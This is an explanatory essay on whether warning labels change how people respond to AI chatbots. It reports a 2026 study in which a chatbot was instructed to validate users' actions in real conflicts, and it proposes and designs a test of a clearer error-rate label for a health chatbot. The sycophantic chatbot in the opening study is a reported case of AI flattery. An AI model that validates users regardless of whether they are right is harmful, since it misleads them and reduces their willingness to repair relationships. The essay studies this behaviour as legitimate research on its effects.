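*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels during a conversation. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Earlier research had found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

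A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version only identified the chatbot as AI, as recent legislative proposals would require. Another added that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest also warned of harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither reliably changed how much people thought they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

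The effects on opinion were also small. The largest was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, meaning that a random person who had seen the warning would be less trusting than a random person who hadn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 or 0.09, which could be due to chance. But the results are also compatible with the strongest warning having reduced that belief by as much as 0.20, more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The gap between opinion and influence may therefore be narrower than the paper's title suggests.

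| Label | Belief or trust | Choices or intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Graded privacy label (Pfeuffer) | Trust rose with the grade | People would pay more for a better grade |
| Facts box added to advertisements (Schwartz and Woloshin) | Much better understanding | 68% chose the better drug, against 31% |
| Facts box instead of text (Brick and colleagues) | 80% of answers right, against 70% | No difference |
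| Supplement disclaimer (Tufts Nutrition Letter) | Little change | Not reported |
| AI facts label (Yoo and colleagues) | Interviews only | Not measured |
| Disclosed limits (Ventura and colleagues) | Some change in ratings of single predictions | Not measured |
| Warning about flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Slightly less trust | No reliable change |

*None of these studies measured how often people checked an AI's answers or how many errors they caught.*

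### Why people may believe a label and act as before

Sometimes people are right not to change what they do after a label corrects their beliefs. Suppose a user learns from a label that a chatbot gets 5% of answers wrong, not 1% as they had thought. If a wrong answer would cost £300, their expected loss is only £15 per answer, so they should not start checking answers if each check takes £20 worth of time. A label that led them to start checking would make them too cautious.

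In other cases, the influence may not depend on what people believe about the product. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings they tested did not reduce those feelings. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads users in general but think they are not susceptible. A warning may even make them feel that they understand the system and can use it safely.

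A user may also accept a warning but not know how to act on it, because a general reminder to be careful does not help them choose which answers to check. The label might work better if it named a specific step and appeared next to the answers where that step matters.

### Rewriting "Certified safe AI"

Suppose a health chatbot carries the mark "Certified safe AI". Adding a disclaimer would repeat the mistake of supplement labels, because users would still see the claim first. It would be better to replace the claim. Here is a possible label for an invented chatbot, with invented results:

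| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version | Example Health 4.1, the version you are using now |
| Use | Whether adults can take two common medicines together. Not tested: children's doses, pregnancy or diagnosis |
| Test | In November 2026, independent pharmacists marked its answers to 2,000 questions |
| Error rate | It missed 20 of 500 dangerous combinations (4 in 100). It wrongly warned against 45 of 1,500 safe ones (3 in 100) |
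| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or when the version changes, if sooner |
| What to check | Before you combine medicines, ask a pharmacist, especially if you take any every day |

The label gives the two error rates separately because missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm. It also gives the number of questions, because some of Brick and colleagues' participants thought "out of 100" meant a study had included only 100 people. It leaves out comparisons such as "half as many errors", which could mean a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Schwartz and Woloshin criticise an advertisement that said a drug cut the risk of stroke by "nearly half", when the risk had fallen by only 1.3 percentage points.

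Even a clear error rate does not show how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. If one in 20 of the combinations people ask about is dangerous, about 0.2% of the chatbot's reassurances will be wrong. If one in four is dangerous, as in the test, about 1.4% will be. The label singles out people who take medicines every day, such as the person with high blood pressure who wants to take ibuprofen, because they may well ask about dangerous combinations more often.

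Most people will not read a six-row label before every answer. The chatbot could show one line beside each answer about combining medicines, such as "Missed 4 in 100 dangerous combinations in tests. Ask a pharmacist first", with a link to the full label. For questions outside the tested use, the line should change to "Not tested for this kind of question".

### Testing the label before launch

A company could test this label by randomly assigning people to see it, the old "Certified safe AI" mark or no label. Each person would read the same chatbot's answers to 20 questions from fictional patients, half of them outside the tested use. They could accept or reject each answer immediately, or first spend 30 seconds checking it in a reliable source. The company would pay them for correct decisions and let them leave when they finished, so that checking took up their own time.

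The company would plant an error in one of the 20 answers, chosen at random. More errors would make the test cheaper, but participants would soon notice that the chatbot was unreliable and ignore the label. With one error per participant, the company would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught. It would need more people to study errors inside and outside the tested use separately.

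Comprehension questions should come after the task, because asking them first would draw attention to the label. Brick and colleagues' 12 questions are a good model, since they covered both the general message and exact numbers. Questions about this label could include "Did the pharmacists test advice about children's doses?" and "Does this result still apply after an update?"

The company should also count how often people reject correct answers, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. If the scope statement works, people who see the new label should look up more of the answers that fall outside the tested use than people in the other groups do.

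Suppose that 75% of people with the new label know that nobody tested children's doses, compared with 20% of people with the old mark, but all three groups catch 40% of the errors. The new label would have corrected a belief without making anyone safer. The company should then change how people check answers, for instance by adding a button beside each one to send it to a pharmacist, and run the test again. If people with the old mark caught only 30%, the company would have good reason to remove it even before a better label was ready.
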